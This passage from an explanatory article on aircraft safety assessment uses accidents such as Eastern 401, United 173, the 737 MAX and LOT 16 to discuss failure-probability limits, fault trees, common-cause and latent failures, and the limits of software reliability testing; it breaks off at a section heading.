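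A false green light needs a different calculation. If an unexpected collapse would be catastrophic, the unlocked gear and the false light together must be extremely improbable. Suppose a leg fails to lock on one landing in 100,000, and its light is wrongly green on one landing in 10,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide on one landing in a billion:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per landing

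The lamp may therefore fail to light about once in a thousand hours, but it may show a false green on no more than about one landing in 10,000. If the gear were more reliable, a higher rate of false greens would be acceptable. If one broken switch could both keep the leg from locking and turn the light green, the faults would not be independent and their probabilities could not simply be multiplied.

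The FAA also expects manufacturers to assess false alarms and to make warnings timely. If a sequence of events could end in catastrophe, a warning must reach the crew while the pilots can still prevent it.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people on board was approaching Miami when the green light for its nose gear did not come on. The captain raised and lowered the gear again, but the light stayed dark. In *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next eight minutes from the flight recorders.

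The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the dark Everglades. The first officer engaged the autopilot on the captain's instruction, then took out the lamp's lens assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer below the cockpit to look through the optical sight, and an airline maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

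Meanwhile the autopilot stopped holding the plane's altitude. Pilots could release this function by pushing on the control wheel with 15 or 20 pounds of force, depending on which of the two autopilot computers was in use. The NTSB thought the captain might have done so by accident as he turned to speak to the second officer. The change triggered no alarm. A small light went out, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels.

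In the last 160 seconds, several reductions in engine power and slight nose-down movements put the aircraft into a descent. A half-second chime signalled that it was 250 feet off its selected altitude, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. About a minute later, an air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were going. His display sometimes showed wrong altitudes for a few sweeps, and the crew's calm answer reassured him. A warning from the instrument that measures height above the ground began two seconds before impact. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later of their injuries.

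Investigators found that both bulbs in the lamp had burned out. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a short summary of the accident, also blames the way the crew divided its duties. Nobody had watched the altitude while several people worked on the lamp.

### United Airlines Flight 173

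Six years later, on 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board lowered its gear on the way into Portland, Oregon. The crew felt a heavy thump, the aircraft swung to the right, and only the nose gear's green light came on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), corrosion had weakened a joint in the cylinder that raises and lowers the right main gear, and the rod had pulled out. Investigators also found damage inside the switch that signals when that leg has locked. Both main legs had extended fully. The crew checked the indicators on the wings, and the first officer told controllers that the gear seemed to be down and locked.

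The captain nevertheless kept the aircraft circling at 5,000 feet while the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. According to a study by the manufacturer, the aircraft had about 13,300 pounds of fuel at the start of this delay and burned 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for an hour.

At about 17:38 the captain told the airline that he had 7,000 pounds of fuel left and would wait another 15 or 20 minutes. By 17:49 the fuel was down to 5,000 pounds, and the fuel pump lights began to blink. At the same rate, the tanks would be empty by about 18:12. When the captain proposed waiting about 15 minutes more, the flight engineer warned that this would leave them very low on fuel. The captain still expected to land at about 18:05, which left a margin of seven minutes.

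The display of total fuel changed only in steps of 1,000 pounds, enough for four and a half minutes of flight, and United calculated that it could plausibly read about 1,200 pounds too high. That error alone could use up most of the seven-minute margin. When the first engine failed, the captain asked why, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." The other engines then failed too, and at about 18:15 the aircraft crashed into a wooded suburb six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

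The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to his crew's warnings about it. It also found that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how serious the shortage was or failed to convey their concern to him. Landing as if the gear had failed would probably have been less dangerous than continuing to circle.

### Whether lamps deserve a stricter class

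The case for putting gear lamps in a stricter class is that engineers are supposed to judge a failure by its effects, and on Flight 401 a burnt-out lamp began a sequence that killed 101 people. The earlier comparison of limits also implies that a minor condition occurring at its maximum allowed rate may lead to a crash no more than once in a million occurrences. If airliners flew ten million hours a year and their gear lamps failed once in a thousand hours, crews would face 10,000 failed lamps a year. One crash in ten years would then mean one per 100,000 failures, ten times the limit.

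Two accidents cannot establish the real rate, because nobody counted the failed indicator lights that caused at most a delay. But they do show that one in a million is a demanding standard for people. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of crew error. If pilots can recognise a failure and deal with it without excessive workload, the guidance allows engineers to assume they will succeed. The crew of Flight 401 had a simple fault, working instruments and an aircraft that flew normally, yet they failed to notice the descent.

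A stricter limit on lamp failures would be a poor remedy, though, because any fault that puzzles a crew can distract them from flying. Such a limit would have made the distraction on Flight 401 less likely, but not the one on Flight 173, which began with a mechanical failure in the landing gear.

A better assessment would give more weight to other failure conditions. On Flight 401, the most dangerous one was losing altitude hold close to the ground without a clear warning. Under the current guidance, a condition that could contribute significantly to a catastrophe if the crew missed it is an unsafe operating condition, and the crew must receive timely information about it. Under the same guidance, an autopilot can have catastrophic failure conditions even though no rule requires the aircraft to carry one. For Flight 173, a better assessment would treat time as limited, because waiting helps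 with a gear problem only while fuel remains.

The accidents are therefore weaker evidence against classing lamp failures as minor than against assuming that a crew with a minor problem will keep flying the aircraft properly. Unlike a better bulb, clearer altitude warnings and a firm rule that one pilot always watches the instruments would help with every kind of distraction.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

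Boeing relied on a similar assumption for a much more powerful system. The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

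Boeing's functional hazard assessment included the case in which MCAS wrongly moved the stabilizer as far as it could. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified this failure as major in the normal range of flight. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the assessment with pilots in a simulator and kept the classification.

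The major class depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier controls. It expected them to respond immediately by pulling on the control column and adjusting the stabilizer, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off its electric motor. Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

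To test them, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a sensor giving a false angle of attack. On the real aircraft, such a sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns that the wing is about to lose lift. It also set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The test pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than the airline pilots would.

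The NTSB examined three flights on which a false sensor reading activated MCAS:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew then completed the flight by adjusting the stabilizer by hand.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.
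- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the motor while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The recorded data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the end, when MCAS made another nose-down movement. All 157 people on board died.

The three crews responded differently, and none matched Boeing's assumptions. By the earlier comparison, a major condition that occurs as often as the limit allows may lead to a crash no more than once in 10,000 occurrences, but two of these three flights crashed. The sample is biased, because investigators looked at these flights only after a crash. Even so, there would have to be about 20,000 such activations for two crashes to amount to one in 10,000.

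The class also affected the design. As first delivered, MCAS could respond to a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had classed its unintended operation as major, which allowed a much weaker defence than a catastrophic class would have. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the design would have conflicted with the principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It also criticised the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, without clear instructions on how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers reassess these assumptions using every alert that could accompany a failure, and change designs, procedures or training where necessary. It asked the FAA to develop better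 methods for testing the assumptions and to require systems that show pilots which action to take first. The NTSB based its account of the accidents on preliminary reports, and it acknowledged that training and experience can also affect how pilots respond.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* criticised the oversight of MCAS as fragmented and described Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for the system. A light might not have helped much if it had only added to the other alerts. A message that identified the false sensor reading and showed the pilots what to do first would have been closer to what the NTSB recommended.

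The FAA's 2024 circular is stricter about assumed crew action. Manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond to a failure should verify that the system gives the necessary indication, and that pilots will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider how the number of simultaneous failures affects the crew. But once they have shown that pilots can recognise the failure and handle the workload, they may treat the response as certain. If a failure would be catastrophic without that response but only major with it, this assumption raises the allowed probability by a factor of 10,000.

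## Designing to the allowed probability and calculating it

Once engineers have classed a failure condition, they know how rare it has to be and must design the system accordingly. They must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however low that failure's calculated probability.

### The rule against single failures

The rule comes from *fail-safe design*, the practice of assuming that any single part will fail and ensuring that this alone is not catastrophic. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume such a failure on any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and to consider further failures on the same flight.

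The rule can look irrational. It forbids a single valve that its maker expects to fail once in ten billion flights, yet allows a pair of independent valves that each fail on three flights in 100,000. The calculated probability that both valves in the pair fail on the same flight is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, nine times the expected failure rate of the single valve.

The justification is that engineers can check only the paired valves' estimated failure rate in service. In a fleet that makes ten million flights a year, the paired valves would fail about 600 times a year, so engineers would soon notice if their estimate was wrong. The single valve should fail about once in a thousand years, which is too rare for anyone to confirm from experience, and the first sign of a mistake might be a crash.

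The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out, but manufacturers can't use probabilities to argue that a failure is implausible. Large structures can be another exception, because an aircraft can't carry a spare for each one. Compliance with separate rules on fatigue and damage may justify assuming that the main structural elements of the landing gear will not break, but it isn't enough for most other structural parts of aircraft systems.

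Some equipment is there only to protect against a rare event, such as a fire in the cargo compartment. The agency estimates the probability of such a fire at about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. If the fire protection has no backup, a single failure that disables it should meet the requirements for a major failure condition.

### Redundancy, separation, monitoring and checks

Designers usually satisfy the rule with *redundancy*, more than one independent way to perform a function. Landing gear normally extends under hydraulic pressure. If that fails, a backup system can release the locks and let the gear fall under its own weight.

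A backup is useful only if it survives whatever disabled the normal system. Designers therefore route the two systems' pipes and cables through different parts of the aircraft and give them different power supplies. They also add monitors that alert the crew to failures. Because a backup does nothing on most flights, the crew may not notice that it has failed. If a monitor cannot detect the failure, mechanics or pilots have to test the backup at regular intervals.

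The FAA lists eleven design techniques, including redundancy, separation, monitoring and testing, and says that one alone is seldom adequate. In the calculation, redundancy lets engineers multiply two small probabilities, and separation gives them grounds for treating the failures as independent. Monitoring and testing shorten the time a backup can remain broken.

The amount of analysis depends on the severity class. For a major failure condition, a manufacturer can usually cite a similar system with a good service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis that combines engineering arguments with numbers, although judgement may be enough for very simple, conventional installations.

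### How a fault tree works

Engineers can analyse failures from the bottom up or from the top down. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, they take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. Doing this for every component of modern electronics is impractical, so they often analyse larger functional blocks instead. In a *fault tree analysis*, they start with a failure condition, such as landing gear that will not extend, and work down to the failures that could cause it.

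Two kinds of branching point, called gates, connect these failures. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For independent failures A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When both probabilities are small, the last term is negligible and engineers can add the two probabilities. Suppose the normal extension system could fail because it has lost hydraulic fluid (6 × 10⁻⁶ per landing), a valve has stuck (3 × 10⁻⁶) or an electrical command does not arrive (10⁻⁶). Any one of these would stop the system from working, so its total failure probability is 10⁻⁵ per landing.

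Engineers then list the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the condition at the top of the fault tree, such as lost fluid together with a dead backup. A cut set with only one failure reveals a single point of failure, which engineers can see before entering any numbers. When the order of failures or repairs matters and a fault tree would be awkward, the FAA recommends Markov analysis, which models a system as a set of states with rates of moving between them.

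### A worked example: extending the landing gear

Take a normal extension system that fails on one landing in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵ per landing. Its backup fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics test it every 1,000 flight hours. The probability that the backup is already dead just before a test is:

1 − e^(−10⁻⁶ × 1,000) ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻³

The gear fails to extend only if the normal system fails and the backup is dead:

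10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per landing

If mechanics test the backup every 100 hours instead, the probability that it is dead is at most 10⁻⁴, and the result falls to 10⁻⁹ per landing. The backup breaks just as often, but it stays broken for only a tenth as long.

These results apply to the last landing before a test. The backup works immediately after a test, so the average over the interval is about half as high: 5 × 10⁻⁹ for tests every 1,000 hours and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for tests every 100 hours. The FAA's worked example uses the higher, end-of-interval value, which is simpler and more conservative.

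A probability of 10⁻⁸ meets the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition but not the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. If the manufacturer classes a landing with no wheels as catastrophic rather than hazardous, mechanics might therefore have to test the backup ten times as often.

Dividing the result by the length of the flight would give a lower figure, but the hours spent in cruise don't make the landing safer. On five-hour flights, 10⁻⁸ per landing would become 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is within the margin of three that the FAA allows. With this averaging, an aircraft on ten-hour flights could be ten times as likely to fail to lower its gear on each landing as an aircraft on one-hour flights and still have the same hourly figure.

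This is why the FAA treats each flight as one hour long for such failures, so the 10⁻⁸ per landing counts as 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Cruise time still matters for the backup, which can break at any point in the flight. After 1,000 flight hours, the backup has had the same time to fail whether the aircraft has made 1,000 one-hour flights or 200 five-hour flights.

### When one event disables both systems

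The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A *common cause* is an event or error that disables several supposedly independent parts. Suppose 1% of the normal system's failures come from events that also disable the backup, such as a tyre burst that cuts both a hydraulic pipe and the backup's cable. Such events happen on 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ of landings. The other 99% of failures lead to a wheels-up landing only if the backup has already failed.

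| Backup tested every | Failures that disable both systems | Both lost through separate failures | Both lost through one event | Total per landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | None | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 hours | None | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 hours | 1% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 hours | 1% | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |

The common cause now accounts for almost all of the total. Testing the backup ten times as often reduces the total by only 8%, and even a backup that never failed on its own would leave it at 10⁻⁷. To bring the shared part down to 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to ensure that no more than one in 10,000 failures of the normal system also disabled the backup. In a fleet making ten million landings a year, the normal system would fail about 100 times, so a shared failure at that rate would occur about once a century, and service records could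 hardly confirm the rate.

If losing both systems would be catastrophic, a tyre burst that disables both makes the design unacceptable, whatever the total probability. The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so the burst breaks the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

Engineers look for such events in three kinds of study:

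- In a *zonal safety analysis*, they go through the aircraft area by area and examine whether a fault in one piece of equipment could damage its neighbours, or whether mechanics could easily make a mistake there.
- In a *particular risk analysis*, they trace what an event from outside the systems would damage, such as a fire, lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre.
- In a *common mode analysis*, they check whether parts treated as independent could share a mistake in specification, manufacture or maintenance.

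A monitor can also share a fault with the part it monitors. The agency's example is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can keep the monitor from detecting the problem.

### Limits on latent failures

Two systems can have a low combined failure probability even when one of them is dangerously unreliable. If a backup is dead on one flight in ten and the normal system fails once in 100 million hours, the two failures coincide at a rate of 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. But a tenth of all flights would depend on a single system without anyone knowing.

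The 2024 rule limits this imbalance for catastrophic combinations of two failures by capping the probability of the latent one at 1 in 1,000 and the rate of the remaining one at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. At both limits, the combination would occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the 10⁻⁹ allowed for a catastrophic condition. So a design with a latent probability of 1 in 1,000 needs a remaining failure rate of no more than about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and one with a remaining failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour needs a latent probability of no more than about 1 in 10,000.

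With tests every 1,000 hours, the gear example just meets both latent-failure limits but exceeds the overall limit of 10⁻⁹. With tests every 100 hours, it meets all three.

The opposite can also happen, as an example in the FAA's circular shows. The published table contains misprinted exponents and compares some per-flight values with per-hour limits, but its failure rates are enough to redo the calculation. For flights of 2.5 hours, its seven combinations of failures add up to about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The design meets the overall limit but breaks the latent-failure limits in two places:

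- One latent failure occurs at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can remain for 1,000 hours, so it may be present with a probability of 4 in 1,000. Together with an active failure of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it gives only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, yet the latent part alone is four times too likely. Tests every 250 hours would bring it down to the limit.
- Another latent failure is present with a probability of only 1 in 100,000. Once it has occurred, either of two active failures would be catastrophic, and these add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is three times the limit and more than the factor of two the FAA tolerates for remote conditions. More frequent tests would not help, because this limit applies to the risk after the latent failure has occurred. The designers would need more reliable active parts, more redundancy, or a monitor that reveals the hidden failure.

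The agency prefers monitoring to testing. Manufacturers should first eliminate latent failures where practical, then use automatic or pilot-initiated tests, such as one that runs when the system is switched on. Scheduled maintenance at long intervals is the least preferred option.

Very frequent maintenance can do harm. Suppose each test of the backup carries a 1-in-10,000 chance that a mechanic leaves it disabled. With tests every 100 hours, the probability that the backup is dead just before the next test would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, which doubles the chance of a wheels-up landing. For latent failures outside the binding two-failure rule, the FAA accepts longer intervals if meeting the 1-in-1,000 criterion would require complex work on the flight line, where mistakes are more likely than in a workshop.

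Before 2024, manufacturers set inspections for these failures as industry practice. The FAA now requires manufacturers to list the maintenance tasks their safety assessments depend on in the airworthiness limitations, the mandatory part of an aircraft's maintenance instructions.

### A fault tree for a regional aircraft

Iven and Zaidi (2022) carried out a fuller calculation in *Validation of the safety requirements of the landing gear*, for the main landing gear in one wing of a regional aircraft. In their design, pressure from a main or an emergency hydraulic supply releases the locks and moves the door and the gear. Four shuttle valves switch between the supplies.

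The study uses its own limits, which are looser than those for airliners. The probability that the gear does not fully extend must be below 10⁻⁶ per flight. A gear leg or door extending by itself in cruise counts as catastrophic, but the limit for it is 10⁻⁷ per flight, and no single failure may cause it. The system is also meant to need no scheduled maintenance for 5,000 flights.

The table groups the causes of a failure to extend, using the component failure rates from the study.

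| Cause | Calculation | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Both hydraulic supplies fail | (2.502 × 10⁻⁵) × (2.505 × 10⁻⁵) | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A lock jams or leaks | 4 × (5 × 10⁻⁸) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| An actuator jams or leaks | 4 × (5 × 10⁻⁸) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A shuttle valve fails to close | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A pipe is blocked | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Any of these | Sum | 8.02 × 10⁻⁷ |

The pumps are by far the least reliable parts. Each loses pressure on one flight in 40,000, which is 500 times as often as an actuator jams. But pump failures contribute less than 0.1% of the total failure probability, because both supplies must fail together. Almost all the risk comes from 13 single failures in the parts the two supplies share. Iven and Zaidi found that adding another pump to each supply would lower the total by only 0.08%, whereas replacing the four shuttle valves with one would roughly halve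 it.

This changes if nobody repairs anything for 5,000 flights. The single failures' contribution grows in proportion to the number of flights, to about 0.004. The probability that both supplies have failed grows with the square of that number, to about 0.016, which is 80% of the 0.0197 total. Redundancy therefore loses much of its value when failed parts stay in service.

Iven and Zaidi conclude that the gear exceeds its limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight after two flights, but they compare the probability accumulated over both flights with the limit for one. The average probability per flight passes 10⁻⁶ only after about 320 flights. Over the full 5,000 flights the average is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, so they are right that the system needs maintenance sooner than planned.

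In cruise, the original design fails both requirements. If the emergency valve opens without a command, which happens on one flight in a million, the gear or door can extend. The redesign adds valves and locks so that several parts must fail at once, which reduces the calculated probability to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per flight. However, an extra lock that holds the gear up in cruise must also release for landing. Including the changes for cruise therefore raised the probability of failure on landing from 4.01 × 10⁻⁷, with the extension changes alone, to 5.01 × 10⁻⁷.

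A probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ means one uncommanded extension in 250 quadrillion flights. This figure depends entirely on the valves and locks failing independently. If 1% of the emergency valve's unwanted openings had a cause that also opened its backups, the probability would be about 10⁻⁸, or 2.5 billion times the calculated value. The landing gear computer, which commands all the valves, could be such a cause, but the study leaves it out of the fault tree. The redesign may well be safer than the original, but the calculation cannot establish that the probability of an uncommanded extension is close to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

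### LOT Flight 16

In the 2011 wheels-up landing at Warsaw, as in the gear example, the normal system failed when the backup could not work. According to the State Commission on Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Final Report* (2017), the official Polish account, the Boeing 767 left Newark on 1 November with 221 passengers and ten crew. As the gear and flaps retracted after take-off, a hydraulic hose to the right main gear failed. The fluid escaped, and the crew saw warnings that the central hydraulic system had lost pressure. They could no longer lower the gear in the normal way.

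The crew completed the checklist for the failure, consulted the airline's maintenance centre and decided to continue to Warsaw. The captain wanted to burn off the heavy load of fuel, according to *Belly down*, a Flight Safety Australia magazine article on the accident. The pilots planned to use the backup extension system, which they had often practised using in a simulator.

The backup did not work on the approach because circuit breaker C829 in its power supply was open, and the crew did not find it. More than eight hours after take-off, they landed with the gear retracted. Nobody was hurt, but the airline scrapped the aircraft.

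In the gear example with tests every 1,000 hours, the chance of losing both systems on a given landing is 1 in 100 million. Once the normal system has failed, the chance that the gear will not extend is the chance that the backup has failed too, which is up to 1 in 1,000. These are not the 767's real figures, but they illustrate how much the risk on a particular flight can differ from the average. The crew of Flight 16 knew the hydraulics had failed and could plan for that, but they learned that the backup had failed too only when they needed it.

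The State Commission on Aircraft Accidents Investigation named the hose, the open breaker and the crew's failure to notice the breaker as separate causes. It listed the breaker's position as a contributing factor, because the breaker was so low on the panel that it was hard to see and easy to knock open. The panel also had no guard to prevent this. Boeing had fitted guards on the production line from the 863rd aircraft, but this was the 659th. The airline had not carried out one of Boeing's service bulletins, and its operations centre lacked effective procedures for giving the crew specialist support.

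A ground engineer had inspected the aircraft before departure, but his checks did not include the cockpit. The first officer checked the cockpit and found nothing wrong, so either the breaker opened later or he missed that it was open. In a fault-tree calculation, a check resets the time for which a hidden failure may have been present, but this is justified only if the check would reveal the failure.

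The breaker also supplied more than the backup gear motor. The commission examined 13 circuits powered through it, including one for automatically operating an emergency turbine. Unless such functions have another power supply, engineers cannot treat their failures as independent, even if the functions appear in different parts of the fault tree.

### Where the calculations go wrong

Errors in estimated failure rates have more effect on the calculation for redundant systems than for single parts. If a part fails three times as often as its maker estimated, a failure condition that depends on it alone is also three times as likely as calculated. A condition that requires two such failures is nine times as likely, and one that requires three is 27 times as likely. Redundancy still makes the failure much rarer, but the calculated probability is less certain than the failure rate of each part.

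Engineers normally use a constant failure rate, but even a rate based on good data fits only the period after manufacturing defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Two identical actuators installed on the same day and carrying the same loads may wear out at about the same time, in which case their failures are no longer independent. The FAA expects manufacturers to consider this when setting replacement times. The NTSB recommended that certification deal fully with failures caused by wear, and the FAA cites this as one of the recommendations behind the 2024 rule.

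The average flight length can also be the wrong basis for the calculation. Suppose flights average three hours, and a slow leak leaves enough hydraulic fluid for a three-hour flight but not for an eight-hour one. A calculation using the average would show no danger, although the longest flights could end without hydraulic pressure. In such cases the FAA requires a model that reflects how the failure depends on flight length.

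Manufacturers have to identify and justify their assumptions and data. If they cannot validate an important assumption or piece of data, they should add a safety margin or show that the uncertainty would not change the conclusion. For a new system, they may start with frequent tests and test less often once service experience supports it.

Missing failure modes are harder to correct for, because engineers cannot put a margin on something they have not thought of. For example, if the test that mechanics run on the gear backup every 100 hours cannot detect 10% of its faults, those faults would occur at only 10⁻⁷ per hour but could stay hidden for the life of the aircraft. After 60,000 hours, the probability that one is present would be about 6 × 10⁻³, or 60 times the 10⁻⁴ in the original calculation. The chance of a wheels-up landing would rise from 10⁻⁹ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and testing more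 often would barely reduce it. Engineers also have no measured failure rate to enter in the fault tree for a design error in software.

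## Software and electronics: assurance levels where probabilities cannot be measured

Valves of the same design wear out at different times, but a programming mistake is present in every copy of the program from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Suppose a braking program divides by the headwind and stops working when the headwind is exactly zero. Every aircraft that lands in still air then loses the function. A spare computer running the same program does not protect against this common-cause failure, because it stops at the same moment.

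Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), call software reliability meaningless in one sense, because a program either matches its specification or does not. But the program's inputs vary at random with winds, sensors and pilots, so its wrong answers also come at random. In principle, these errors have a rate per flight hour, which engineers could enter in a fault tree if they could measure it.

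Complex electronics have the same problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reject the suggestion that designers should build a function in hardware instead of software, because equally complex hardware may be just as hard to validate. Engineers can measure how often chips burn out, but a mistake in a chip's logic is a design error, like a mistake in software.

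### How long a test would take

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and the hours of testing are independent of one another and representative of real flight. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who sees no failure can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the one for which:

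e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3/T

A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, three times the limit for an indicator lamp. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Testing a thousand units at once would still take about 342 years. If the program fails during the test, correcting it produces a different program, and the testers must start again.

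Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

To avoid restarting the tests after each correction, engineers have tried using a *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates how reliable a program has become from the times between its past failures. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error alone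 would require running it for about 340,000 years. For five other programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The model does so badly because testers find the frequent errors first. The errors that remain are rarer, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system, where increasing total test time twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

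Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer should believe after a test without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is even. The chance of completing the 60 million flight hours in the earlier fleet example without a failure is about 1 in 60,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion failure-free hours. An observer who starts with a more favourable opinion can manage with less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion, which the observer has to justify.

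### Evidence other than testing

A good record with the same development method is one possible justification. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A company whose last eight programs all met the target would have a 90% chance of meeting it with the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it treats the projects as alike and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The company would also have to know that the first eight programs met the target, which raises the same measurement problem.

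Programmers can also sometimes gain confidence by proving mathematically that code matches a formal specification, which covers inputs they would never have thought to test. But a proof may contain mistakes, and it doesn't show that the specification itself is safe for the aircraft. The danger in MCAS lay in what Boeing had specified, so such a proof would not have removed it. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long test justifies only modestly more confidence than either does alone.

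Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their main conclusion still valid. Computers had become so cheap that engineers could test software on large numbers of simulated machines. Ten thousand of them running at ten times normal speed would finish the 342,000-year test in about three and a half years. The main doubts would then be whether the simulated flights resemble real ones and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

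Later Bayesian work also separates a claim, such as "the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹", from an assessor's confidence in it, which might be 60% or 99%. Littlewood and Strigini would now put more emphasis on the confidence, since it can account for doubts about assumptions as well as test results. They also argue that careful development is mainly evidence that a program contains no dangerous error at all. It is only weak evidence of whether a program that does contain one will fail once in a million hours or once in a billion.

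The probability of perfection can be more useful than it sounds. A fleet that flies 60 million hours has a 94% chance of never experiencing a failure condition that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an assessor is justifiably 94% sure that a program has no dangerous error, the fleet has at least the same chance of avoiding such a failure. But if a failure does occur, one with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would most likely happen only once, whereas an imperfect program might fail every week.

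Experience in service then adds to this confidence faster than it would for an observer who starts from ignorance. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of perfection and the fleet flies T hours without a failure. The chance of another T hours without one is now at least 97%, however often an imperfect program would fail, compared with 50% under the earlier formula. The weak point is justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry collects little evidence for such figures, for example on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

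### Writing the program several times

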